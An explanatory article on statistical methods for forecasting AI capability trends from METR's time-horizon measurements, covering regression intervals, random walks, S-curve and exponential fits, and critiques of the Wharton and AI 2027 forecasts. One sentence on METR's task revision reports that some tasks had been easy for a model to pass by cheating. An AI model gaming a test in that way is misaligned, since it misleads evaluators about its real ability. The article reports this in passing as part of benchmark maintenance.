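With three points, *s* can be calculated, but from a single spare piece of information, known as one degree of freedom. A forecaster gets a 95% interval by multiplying the square root of the variance by a number from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in *s* itself. That multiplier falls quickly at first:

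| Number of points | Degrees of freedom | 95% multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 18 | 2.1 |

A line that fits three points closely can still give a forecast with a very wide error. A line through the logarithms of METR's time horizons for GPT-4 from March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 passes within about 30% of each horizon and gives a doubling time of 155 days. It forecasts a horizon of 22 hours for November 2026, but the 95% interval runs from less than two minutes to about 19,000 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work.

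Readers would be right to reject such a range, because other knowledge rules out most of it. For example, AI companies don't usually lose the ability to build good models. A forecaster who relies on such knowledge should state it, because it doesn't come from the three points.

METR's announcement contains new estimates for five more models: the November 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. A regression on all eight gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's own fit. The forecast for November 2026 is 32 hours, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 240 hours. Adding the five points reduces the error in each direction from a factor of more than 800 to a factor of seven.

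This interval is much wider than the 26 to 57 hours obtained from METR's interval for the doubling time, because an interval for the doubling time covers only uncertainty about the slope. A forecast for a particular model also has to allow for how far that model may lie from the line, which people who quote doubling times often miss. The eight models lie quite far from it. For example, the line puts GPT-4o's horizon at more than 14 minutes, but METR measured 5.

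Another useful check is to refit the trend with each point left out in turn. Without the March 2023 GPT-4, the doubling time falls from 131 days to 104. Leaving out any other single model changes it by about a week at most. GPT-4 has the largest effect because its date is furthest from the average, so the eight-model estimate depends heavily on how well METR measured that one model.

### When progress wanders

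The regression formula assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. The eight residuals don't look independent. The first model is well above the line, the next two are well below it, and most of the later ones are above. A curve might describe them better than a line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that several shapes fit METR's data about equally well. Alternatively, good and bad luck may permanently shift the path of progress.

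A random walk with drift describes progress in which the effects of luck last. Each year the logarithm of the quantity changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year's growth starts from the new level, whereas regression assumes a return to the trend line after a lucky year. If a company discovers a better training method, for instance, later models will probably use it too, so the gain doesn't disappear.

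The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the past yearly changes. Suppose the logarithm was 2, 5, 4 and 8 in four successive years. The changes are 3, −1 and 4, which average 2. Dividing the difference between the first and last values by three years also gives 2. The values in between always cancel, because each one is added in one change and subtracted in the next. As Farmer and Lafond note, you need only two points to estimate the drift.

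The best argument for forecasting from two snapshots is that, if progress is a random walk, the first and last points give the same central forecast as the full record. On METR's figures, that forecast is 28 hours, at a doubling time of 151 days. With the points in between, a forecaster can also estimate how large the shocks are, and therefore how wrong the forecast may be.

The size of the error depends on σ, the standard deviation of a yearly shock; *m*, the number of years between the first and last data points; and τ, the number of years ahead being forecast.

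1. The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is σ²/*m*. The forecast applies the same mistaken drift τ times, which multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². This contributes σ²τ²/*m*.

2. Over the next τ years there will be τ new shocks. They are independent, so their variances add up to σ²τ.

Past shocks cause the first error and future shocks cause the second, so the two are independent as well. The total variance is:

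σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The next table gives the square root of this, the typical error, as a multiple of σ.

| Years ahead | One past year (*m* = 1) | Ten past years (*m* = 10) | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

For a forecast one year ahead, using a ten-year record instead of a one-year record reduces the typical error by about a quarter, because most of the remaining error comes from next year's unpredictable shock. For a forecast ten years ahead, it reduces the error by more than half. When a forecaster extends a one-year trend by ten years, the badly estimated drift accounts for 100σ² of the total error variance of 110σ², and future shocks account for the other 10σ².

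In this formula *m* is a length of time, not the number of points, so two snapshots ten years apart estimate the drift as well as eleven yearly ones. But two snapshots can't be used to estimate σ, because they give only one change and there is no other change to compare it with. With *m* yearly changes there are *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. Three yearly points give two changes, which again leaves one degree of freedom and the same multiplier of 12.7.

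The random walk, applied to METR's eight models with an allowance for the uneven gaps between them, has a σ of about 1.6 doublings a year. Its 95% interval for November 2026 runs from about 1 hour to about 700 hours, compared with 4 to 240 hours under regression. The random walk's interval is probably too wide, because the method treats the drop from o3 to Claude Opus 4 as permanent, when it was more likely a measurement error or a difference between two companies. Regression's interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats every surprise as temporary. AI progress is likely to include both lasting and temporary surprises, so a better interval is probably somewhere between the two.

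### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their formula described real forecast errors. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

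The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a typical miss was about 1.4 times the expected size. The researchers attributed this to correlation between successive shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Correlated shocks cancel out less than independent ones do, and a five-year record may consist largely of a single run of fast or slow progress.

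Once adjusted for this correlation, the model matched the errors at all horizons from one to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond partly ensured this match by choosing the adjustment's strength to fit those same errors, and the value they needed was more than twice the average in the individual records. The 6,391 forecasts are also far from independent, because a technology's cost in a given year is the starting point for some forecasts and the outcome for others. To allow for this, they generated thousands of artificial sets of technologies and repeated the whole procedure on them. The simplest version of the formula, without correlated shocks, clearly failed that test.

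Excluding 13 technologies makes the test easier than real forecasting. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, whose cost showed no clear trend. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 using each technology's full record, but a forecaster partway through that record would not have known which technologies would keep improving. Even among the 53, progress at longer range was slightly slower than forecast, though there were few long records to confirm this.

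Forecasts also improved steadily as the researchers extended the record they used from four yearly changes to 16, even though some technologies had clearly changed pace during that time. This counts against starting METR's trend in 2024 just because recent growth looks faster, although AI could be an exception.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable in the study. The yearly shock was typically about three-quarters of the yearly improvement, both measured in logarithms. The ratio for METR's eight models is about two-thirds, which fits this pattern even though their horizons grew about twice as fast as DNA sequencing costs fell. DNA sequencing was the fastest-improving technology in the study.

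Two snapshots alone give no error margin, but a forecaster can use this pattern to estimate one. Take the invented AI system whose task length went from one hour to four hours in a year, a gain of two doublings. Three-quarters of that is a shock of about one and a half doublings. With one past year and one year ahead, the typical error is 1.4 times as large, or a little over two doublings. The central forecast is 16 hours, and the 95% interval runs from about 50 minutes to about 300 hours. The method is crude because it uses data on costs to estimate the uncertainty of an ability and treats the two measurements as exact.

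### When the measurements change

The horizons are estimates, and they can change after a forecaster has used them. For its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some instructions had been confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks had been easy for a model to pass by cheating. METR also moved its tests to different software, which made a comparatively small difference.

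| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but with the new tasks the older ones looked weaker and the newer ones stronger, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new collection is better and has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimate was only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, even though the interval was meant to cover a completely fresh set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same as before.

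The revision had a much larger effect on the closest pairs. The two versions of GPT-4 give a doubling time of about one year on the old tasks and 16 years on the new ones. For the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time only fell from 172 days to 151.

The two sets of results are also easy to mix by accident. Someone who takes o3's old figure of 94 minutes from an article and Claude Opus 4.5's new figure of 320 minutes from METR's website will get a doubling time of 126 days instead of 158. METR deliberately mixes the two sets in its trend since 2019, because it didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. The same problem will arise with the longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Adding the update's estimates to the January figures would be safe only if enough of the older models had also been run on the longer tasks.

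The number of tasks that would take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which helped narrow the intervals for the best models. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. A March 2026 analysis for METR found that about 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include several whose lengths METR overestimated, for the same reason that record-setting models tend to be overrated.

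### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the range

All these problems affected Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, up from about six for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Even if the figure for GPT-5.2 is exactly right, that range allows anything from a slight decline to an elevenfold increase in two months. Many people nonetheless took the 12-hour estimate as a sign that progress was speeding up.

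The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that a single task more or less could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

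The March analysis tried several reasonable changes, most of which lowered the figure. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from four machine-learning research problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and the high scores seemed genuine. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the estimate by 25–40%, though the correction method was very uncertain. All these results lie within the published interval, so they are more a reason to take that interval seriously than to prefer an estimate of 7 hours to one of 12.

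A record-setter at the top of the range is therefore a poor choice for one of only two snapshots, because it is usually the least precisely measured result, even though it is the most recent and impressive. Regression reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because an ordinary regression gives a horizon with an interval of 5 to 66 hours as much weight as one that METR knows to within a factor of two. A forecaster can correct this by giving less weight to the uncertain points, or by repeating the fit with the newest model at each end of its interval.

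METR calculates its published intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and the AI's attempts, and seeing how much the horizon varies. The intervals therefore cover luck in which tasks METR included, but not errors in the human time for each task, which the method treats as exact.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November, treating the human completion times as uncertain. It accounted for tasks that only a few people had completed, tasks whose length METR had estimated, and failed attempts. Failed attempts matter because METR averages only the successful times. If one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after ten, METR's average is four hours, which makes the task look shorter than it is.

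The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%.

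Forecasting how many times longer AI's tasks will be in a year is therefore safer than forecasting when they will reach a particular length, such as a 40-hour week. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons moves the date by about five months in either direction, on top of any error in the trend.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias and has asked METR for the data. If so, METR's figures would understate how long an ordinary professional needs for the hard tasks but not the easy ones, which would affect the slope of the trend as well as its level. For example, if the true times were twice as long for tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and unchanged for those near GPT-4's, the doubling time between the two models would be 131 days instead of 151.

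## Deciding between a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve

A doubling time describes a trend well only if growth is exponential, and two measurements can't establish that. Suppose a quantity is 1 at time 0 and 2 at time 1. All four of these curves pass through both points:

| Curve | Time 2 | Time 5 | Time 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 20 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 19.1 |
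| Exponential | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 4.3 | 96 | about 40,000 |

The last curve reaches infinity at time 10. The list could go on forever, because adding any constant multiple of *t*(*t* − 1) to a curve through the two points gives another curve through both. The added term is zero at times 0 and 1, but it can take the curve almost anywhere afterwards.

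A third measurement at time 2, one step ahead, might rule out the straight line, but the S-curve and the exponential differ by only 5% there. The choice between those two matters much more for longer forecasts, because the exponential is more than twice as high as the S-curve at time 5 and 13 times as high at time 8, seven steps ahead.

### Why the ceiling stays hidden

An S-curve through these two points with a ceiling of *K* has a value of 4 − 4/*K* at time 2, so a ceiling of 20 gives 3.8. A measurement 5% too low (3.61) would put the estimated ceiling at about 10, and one 5% too high (3.99) would put it at 400. With a slightly larger error, the measurement would be 4 or more, and no S-curve would pass through all three points. METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two, which is much more than 5%.

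More measurements help distinguish an S-curve from an exponential only once growth has slowed noticeably. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so it is 1% lower than at the start when the trend is at 1% of the ceiling, and 20% lower at 20%. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. A 20% lower growth rate would lengthen it to 164 days, barely outside that interval. So with data of this quality, a ceiling can't be clearly detected until the trend is within about a factor of five of it. At the original pace, the trend would cover that factor of five in ten months.

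METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. METR also calls the S-curve a poor fit because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. This second reason is weaker, because an S-curve with a distant ceiling is almost identical to an exponential and so can't fit much worse. When the longest horizon was 320 minutes, METR's data could hardly have excluded a ceiling of 27 hours.

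### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests several shapes on the same results. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts from broad assumptions about each unknown and uses the data to narrow them. The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, which tends to rise with the logarithm of the time people need to do the task. If ability rises in a straight line, time horizons therefore grow exponentially. The paper also tests a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve for ability.

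The four versions were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fitting. These are the average dates on which each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals:

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
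| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Switching from the exponential to the quadratic moves the one-month date forward by ten months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. The exponential's own interval for the one-month date is 14 months wide. Reporting only that interval leaves out a similar amount of uncertainty from the choice of curve, and the possibility that the date never comes. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact.

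The power law allowed for growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data did not shift that date from its value under the starting assumptions, so they contain no information about when, or whether, the curve would reach infinity.

A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out models from before 2024, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit the whole period best. The author added the older models, but the four shapes still scored about the same. The longer record also had a kink that no single smooth curve fit well, so two straight segments might fit better. *METR Time Horizons* describes the trend this way, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It forecasts that the slower pace will return in 2026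 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

The other dispute was about METR's 80% horizons. The author had claimed that they were about ten times too long because they described a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas a randomly chosen task may be much harder. The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the horizons already take the hard ones into account. The author conceded that this part of the criticism was wrong.

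A statistician who works with METR built a separate Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Counting the harder tasks the way the reanalysis does delays the forecast date for month-long tasks at 80% reliability by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the curve.

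The most recent models affect the choice of shape most, but their horizons are the least certain. METR found that other reasonable methods of calculating horizons from test results lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and generally change those of older models less. Using one of these methods would bend the end of the trend downwards and make an S-curve look more plausible, even though the AI systems would be the same.

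### The Wharton S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a slowdown just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to data from the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection far in the future.

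Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured error. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 30 but adds less than 1 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% adds nearly 190. In logarithms, the GPT-2 error counts more than a thousand times as much as the GPT-5 error.

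The Wharton S-curve depends almost entirely on the last few models, even though the researchers fitted it to 15 models. Fitting to logarithms is better here, because METR's measurement errors are closer to a constant factor than to a constant number of minutes. But it also gives a tiny model from 2019 as much influence as the latest one.

The S-curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, while METR's exponential missed them by about 18 minutes. This is weak evidence for the S-curve because Ge and colleagues had chosen it to minimize this kind of error, and because it has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair.

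Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. Their second model treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model, which improves with more data and computing, and the other represents reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so reasoning can keep the time horizon growing while the base model levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as the curves pass their inflection points one after another, and levels off after the last one does.

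Fitting the formula to METR's data puts the base model's inflection in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026, a year after the simple S-curve's. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, as it must, because the formula contains no third S-curve. The researchers acknowledge this and leave others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

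The researchers also tried two exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and the typical miss rose to 54 minutes. The two-exponential formula can reproduce METR's single exponential if the reasoning part is zero, so it should have been able to match METR's typical miss of 18 minutes. It did worse because the researchers fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks but judged it by errors in minutes, so the larger miss is not good evidence against exponential growth.

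Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either view. They had too few models to set any aside for testing, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth. The later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

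Results from the next models soon tested the simple S-curve. That curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in June 2025. According to a thread on *tdko's Shortform*, METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of that date were 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. A curve passing between them therefore has a ceiling between three hours and just over four and a half.

| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% horizon |
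|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | about 16 hours |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, also given in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), was already above the ceiling when it became public, seven weeks before the Wharton preprint. One such result could be a measurement error. The other three results come from METR's revised tasks, on which o3 and GPT-5 also scored higher. The same reasoning would put the ceiling for those tasks between four and seven hours. GPT-5.2 is within that range, and so is the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview is at about 16 hours, so the fitted ceiling is no longer credible.

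The two-component model is harder to check because it predicted a slowdown only from mid-2026, and by then METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The available evidence is against a slowdown, since METR found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from time horizons.

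Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from this data are fragile, and their own S-curve turned out to be a good example.

### Judging a trend by its age

In a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated forecasts that solar power growth would level off. He argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon should explain what will stop it. He thinks people with no explanation should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

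Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so the rule gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two.

The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Alexander illustrates this with a geyser. One that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to erupt again within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to. People come across technology trends less randomly, because they start arguing about a trend once it becomes conspicuous. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, and if most people notice it then, the trend has less time left than its age suggests.

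The result also depends on the starting date. Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. METR's figures suggest that growth sped up in 2024, which would make the current trend about 2.4 years old in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/4.4, or 45%, twice Alexander's figure. In both calculations, any change of shape ends the trend, including a further acceleration, so neither figure is the probability that AI progress levels off.

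Technologies usually follow S-curves, but that doesn't determine when progress will level off, because an S-curve could flatten at ten-hour tasks or at century-long ones. The common claim that inflections often come early is doubtful for curves like the Wharton one. Going from GPT-2's two-second horizon to a ceiling of one working month takes about 18 doublings, and the inflection would come after 17 of them. Other kinds of S-curve slow down gradually from the beginning, but METR's record shows growth speeding up.

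People who expect an early slowdown also point to the "AI winters", roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and interest collapsed. Those periods are hard to see in a chart of how well computers played chess, so a loss of enthusiasm need not show up in measured ability.

The age rule is a reasonable reply to someone who expects the trend to stop this year but can't say why. It is a much weaker argument for expecting seven more years at the current pace, and any knowledge of what causes the trend is a better basis for a forecast.

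### Growth faster than exponential

*AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write, is a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It drew on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The model's two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth in time horizons and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

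The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9*ⁿ*) months, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The table shows the results for the horizons at which Jurkovic and Lifland expected a superhuman coder, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
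|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Raising the target horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years, an 80-fold increase, delays the date when the accelerating curve reaches it by only eight months. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, focused mainly on this curve. The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only one-nanosecond tasks would get there just as soon. A Reddit user reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

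titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as exact, although the results depend heavily on it. Their allowance for AI speeding up research was a further problem. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3–30%. The model applied the same speed-up to the exponential curve, so that curve grew faster than exponentially too.

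To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 points. Both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

In arguing for acceleration, the forecasters suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI has far more examples of short projects to learn from than of long ones. Even if the forecasters are right, their argument supports acceleration in general, not this particular curve.

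Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, acknowledged that titotal had found real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better model. Lifland had by then revised the model to include uncertainty about the 10%, and the median date in his preferred version had become about two years later, 2030. None of the scenario's authors had originally put their median in 2027.

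titotal's criticism of the curve is convincing. Eleven points can't justify giving 40% of the probability to a formula that must reach infinity within four years. This doesn't count against faster-than-exponential growth in general, which would follow naturally if better AI sped up the research that produces still better AI.

METR's November 2026 findings about Anthropic look like such growth, because a capability index that rises in a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. But more than one shape fits those points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. One year of data is too little to tell whether the pace changed once, which would lead to another exponential, or growth keeps accelerating,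 which would lead to something like the curve in *AI 2027*.

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the past year. Kokotajlo now expects AI systems to start rapidly improving themselves in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than on the *AI 2027* curve. Both could be right, since ability on tests and usefulness at work can grow at different rates.

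### Continuing a curve by eye

Many people guess where a trend is heading instead of using a formula. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponentially growing series shown as numbers or graphs. Often, two-thirds of participants gave estimates below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

*Trend damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) found that people extending a rising trend usually forecast too little growth, but forecast too much if the trend is shallow or already slowing. It suggests that people have adapted to the trends they normally meet. Someone looking at a chart of time horizons with a linear scale will therefore tend to forecast too little if growth is exponential, and too much if it has begun to level off. A log scale removes part of the problem, but it makes a straight continuation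 look like the obvious choice.

### Averaging over shapes

If several shapes fit about equally well, picking one makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, allowed for this informally in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that the long-run pace pointed to a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued. This approach averages two exponentials and leaves out any slowdown.

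1. Keep every shape that fits about equally well, including at least one that slows down, one that stays exponential and one that speeds up.

2. Divide the probability among those three behaviours before looking at what they forecast. Equal thirds are a sensible start if the data don't favour any of them. Dividing it equally among the curves themselves would give acceleration twice the weight just because someone had fitted both a quadratic and a power law.

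3. For each behaviour, estimate the probability that the event happens by a fixed date, and average those probabilities. Averaging the curves doesn't work. In the opening example, the average of 256 and 19.1 is about 138, which is far from both. Averaging the dates doesn't work either if one of them is "never".

4. When new measurements arrive, move weight towards the shapes that predicted them best.

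Here is the method applied to the Bayesian reanalysis to estimate when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. The probabilities are approximate, read from the reanalysis's published intervals, and the accelerating row averages the quadratic and the power law.

| Behaviour | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 1/3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
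| Exponential | 1/3 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Accelerates | 1/3 | 55% | 98% | 100% |
| Average | | 18% | 59% | 67% |

A forecaster who trusted only the exponential would give almost no chance of month-long tasks by the end of 2027 and near certainty by the end of 2030. The average gives 18% by the end of 2027 and 67% by the end of 2030. It still rises by 41 percentage points during 2028, so it is definite enough for later measurements to test.

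The last third depends entirely on the weight given to levelling off, and anyone with good evidence about what drives AI progress should change that weight. The zeros also overstate the certainty, because the S-curve's ceiling is poorly known. Once Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, a four-hour ceiling should have kept almost none of its weight, and part of that weight should have moved to S-curves with higher ceilings, which METR's data could not rule out.

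## Tying the trend to its causes and handling changes of pace

A trend line plotted against time summarizes several causes that grew over the same years, and it stays straight only while their combined growth is steady. In 1975, Moore split his own trend, the growth in components per chip, into three sources and saw that one of them was nearly used up.

The main causes of AI progress are computing power, the money spent on it, better algorithms, and data. The data includes text to learn from and practice tasks that a program can grade. AI systems also help with the research, mostly by speeding up the search for better algorithms.

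Forecasters often combine computing power and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. This is the amount of computing that would have been necessary to reach the same ability with the algorithms of some fixed earlier year. If *C* is the computing a company actually uses and *A* is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to that year, then effective compute *E* is:

*E* = *C* × *A*, so log *E* = log *C* + log *A*

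Growth rates measured in doublings add together because the logarithms do. If computing grows fourfold a year (2 doublings) and efficiency grows threefold (about 1.6 doublings), effective compute grows by about 3.6 doublings a year, or 12-fold.

The formula is true by definition, since *A* is whatever improvement *C* doesn't account for. It yields a forecast only if we also assume that ability follows effective compute, for example that each doubling of effective compute lengthens AI's time horizon by the same factor.

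### What happens when compute growth halves

In the next table, computing grows by one doubling a year instead of two. The horizon starts at 320 minutes, which is METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and the original doubling time is 131 days, also from METR. The growth rates for computing and efficiency are invented.

| Scenario | Computing, per year | Efficiency, per year | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after three years |
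|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4-fold | 3-fold | 131 days | about 1,750 hours |
| Compute growth halves | 2-fold | 3-fold | 182 days | about 350 hours |
| Compute growth halves, and efficiency growth with it | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 262 days | about 97 hours |

The last row matters because researchers look for better algorithms by training models to test ideas, so with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker note that computing and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They show that if efficiency gains come from computing used for research, horizons must grow in proportion to computing. Using OpenAI's own projections of its future computing, they found that month-long tasks at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than the plain trend suggests. They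 assume that AI won't speed up research enough to replace the missing computing, but most of the recent evidence is about whether it could.

A forecaster can split computing in the same way, into spending and the amount of computing a dollar buys. If spending triples each year and a dollar buys a third more, computing quadruples. Once spending stops growing, computing grows by only a third a year, and the growth of effective compute in the example falls from 12-fold to fourfold a year. A forecaster who extends the line for five years is therefore also forecasting how much companies will be willing to spend.

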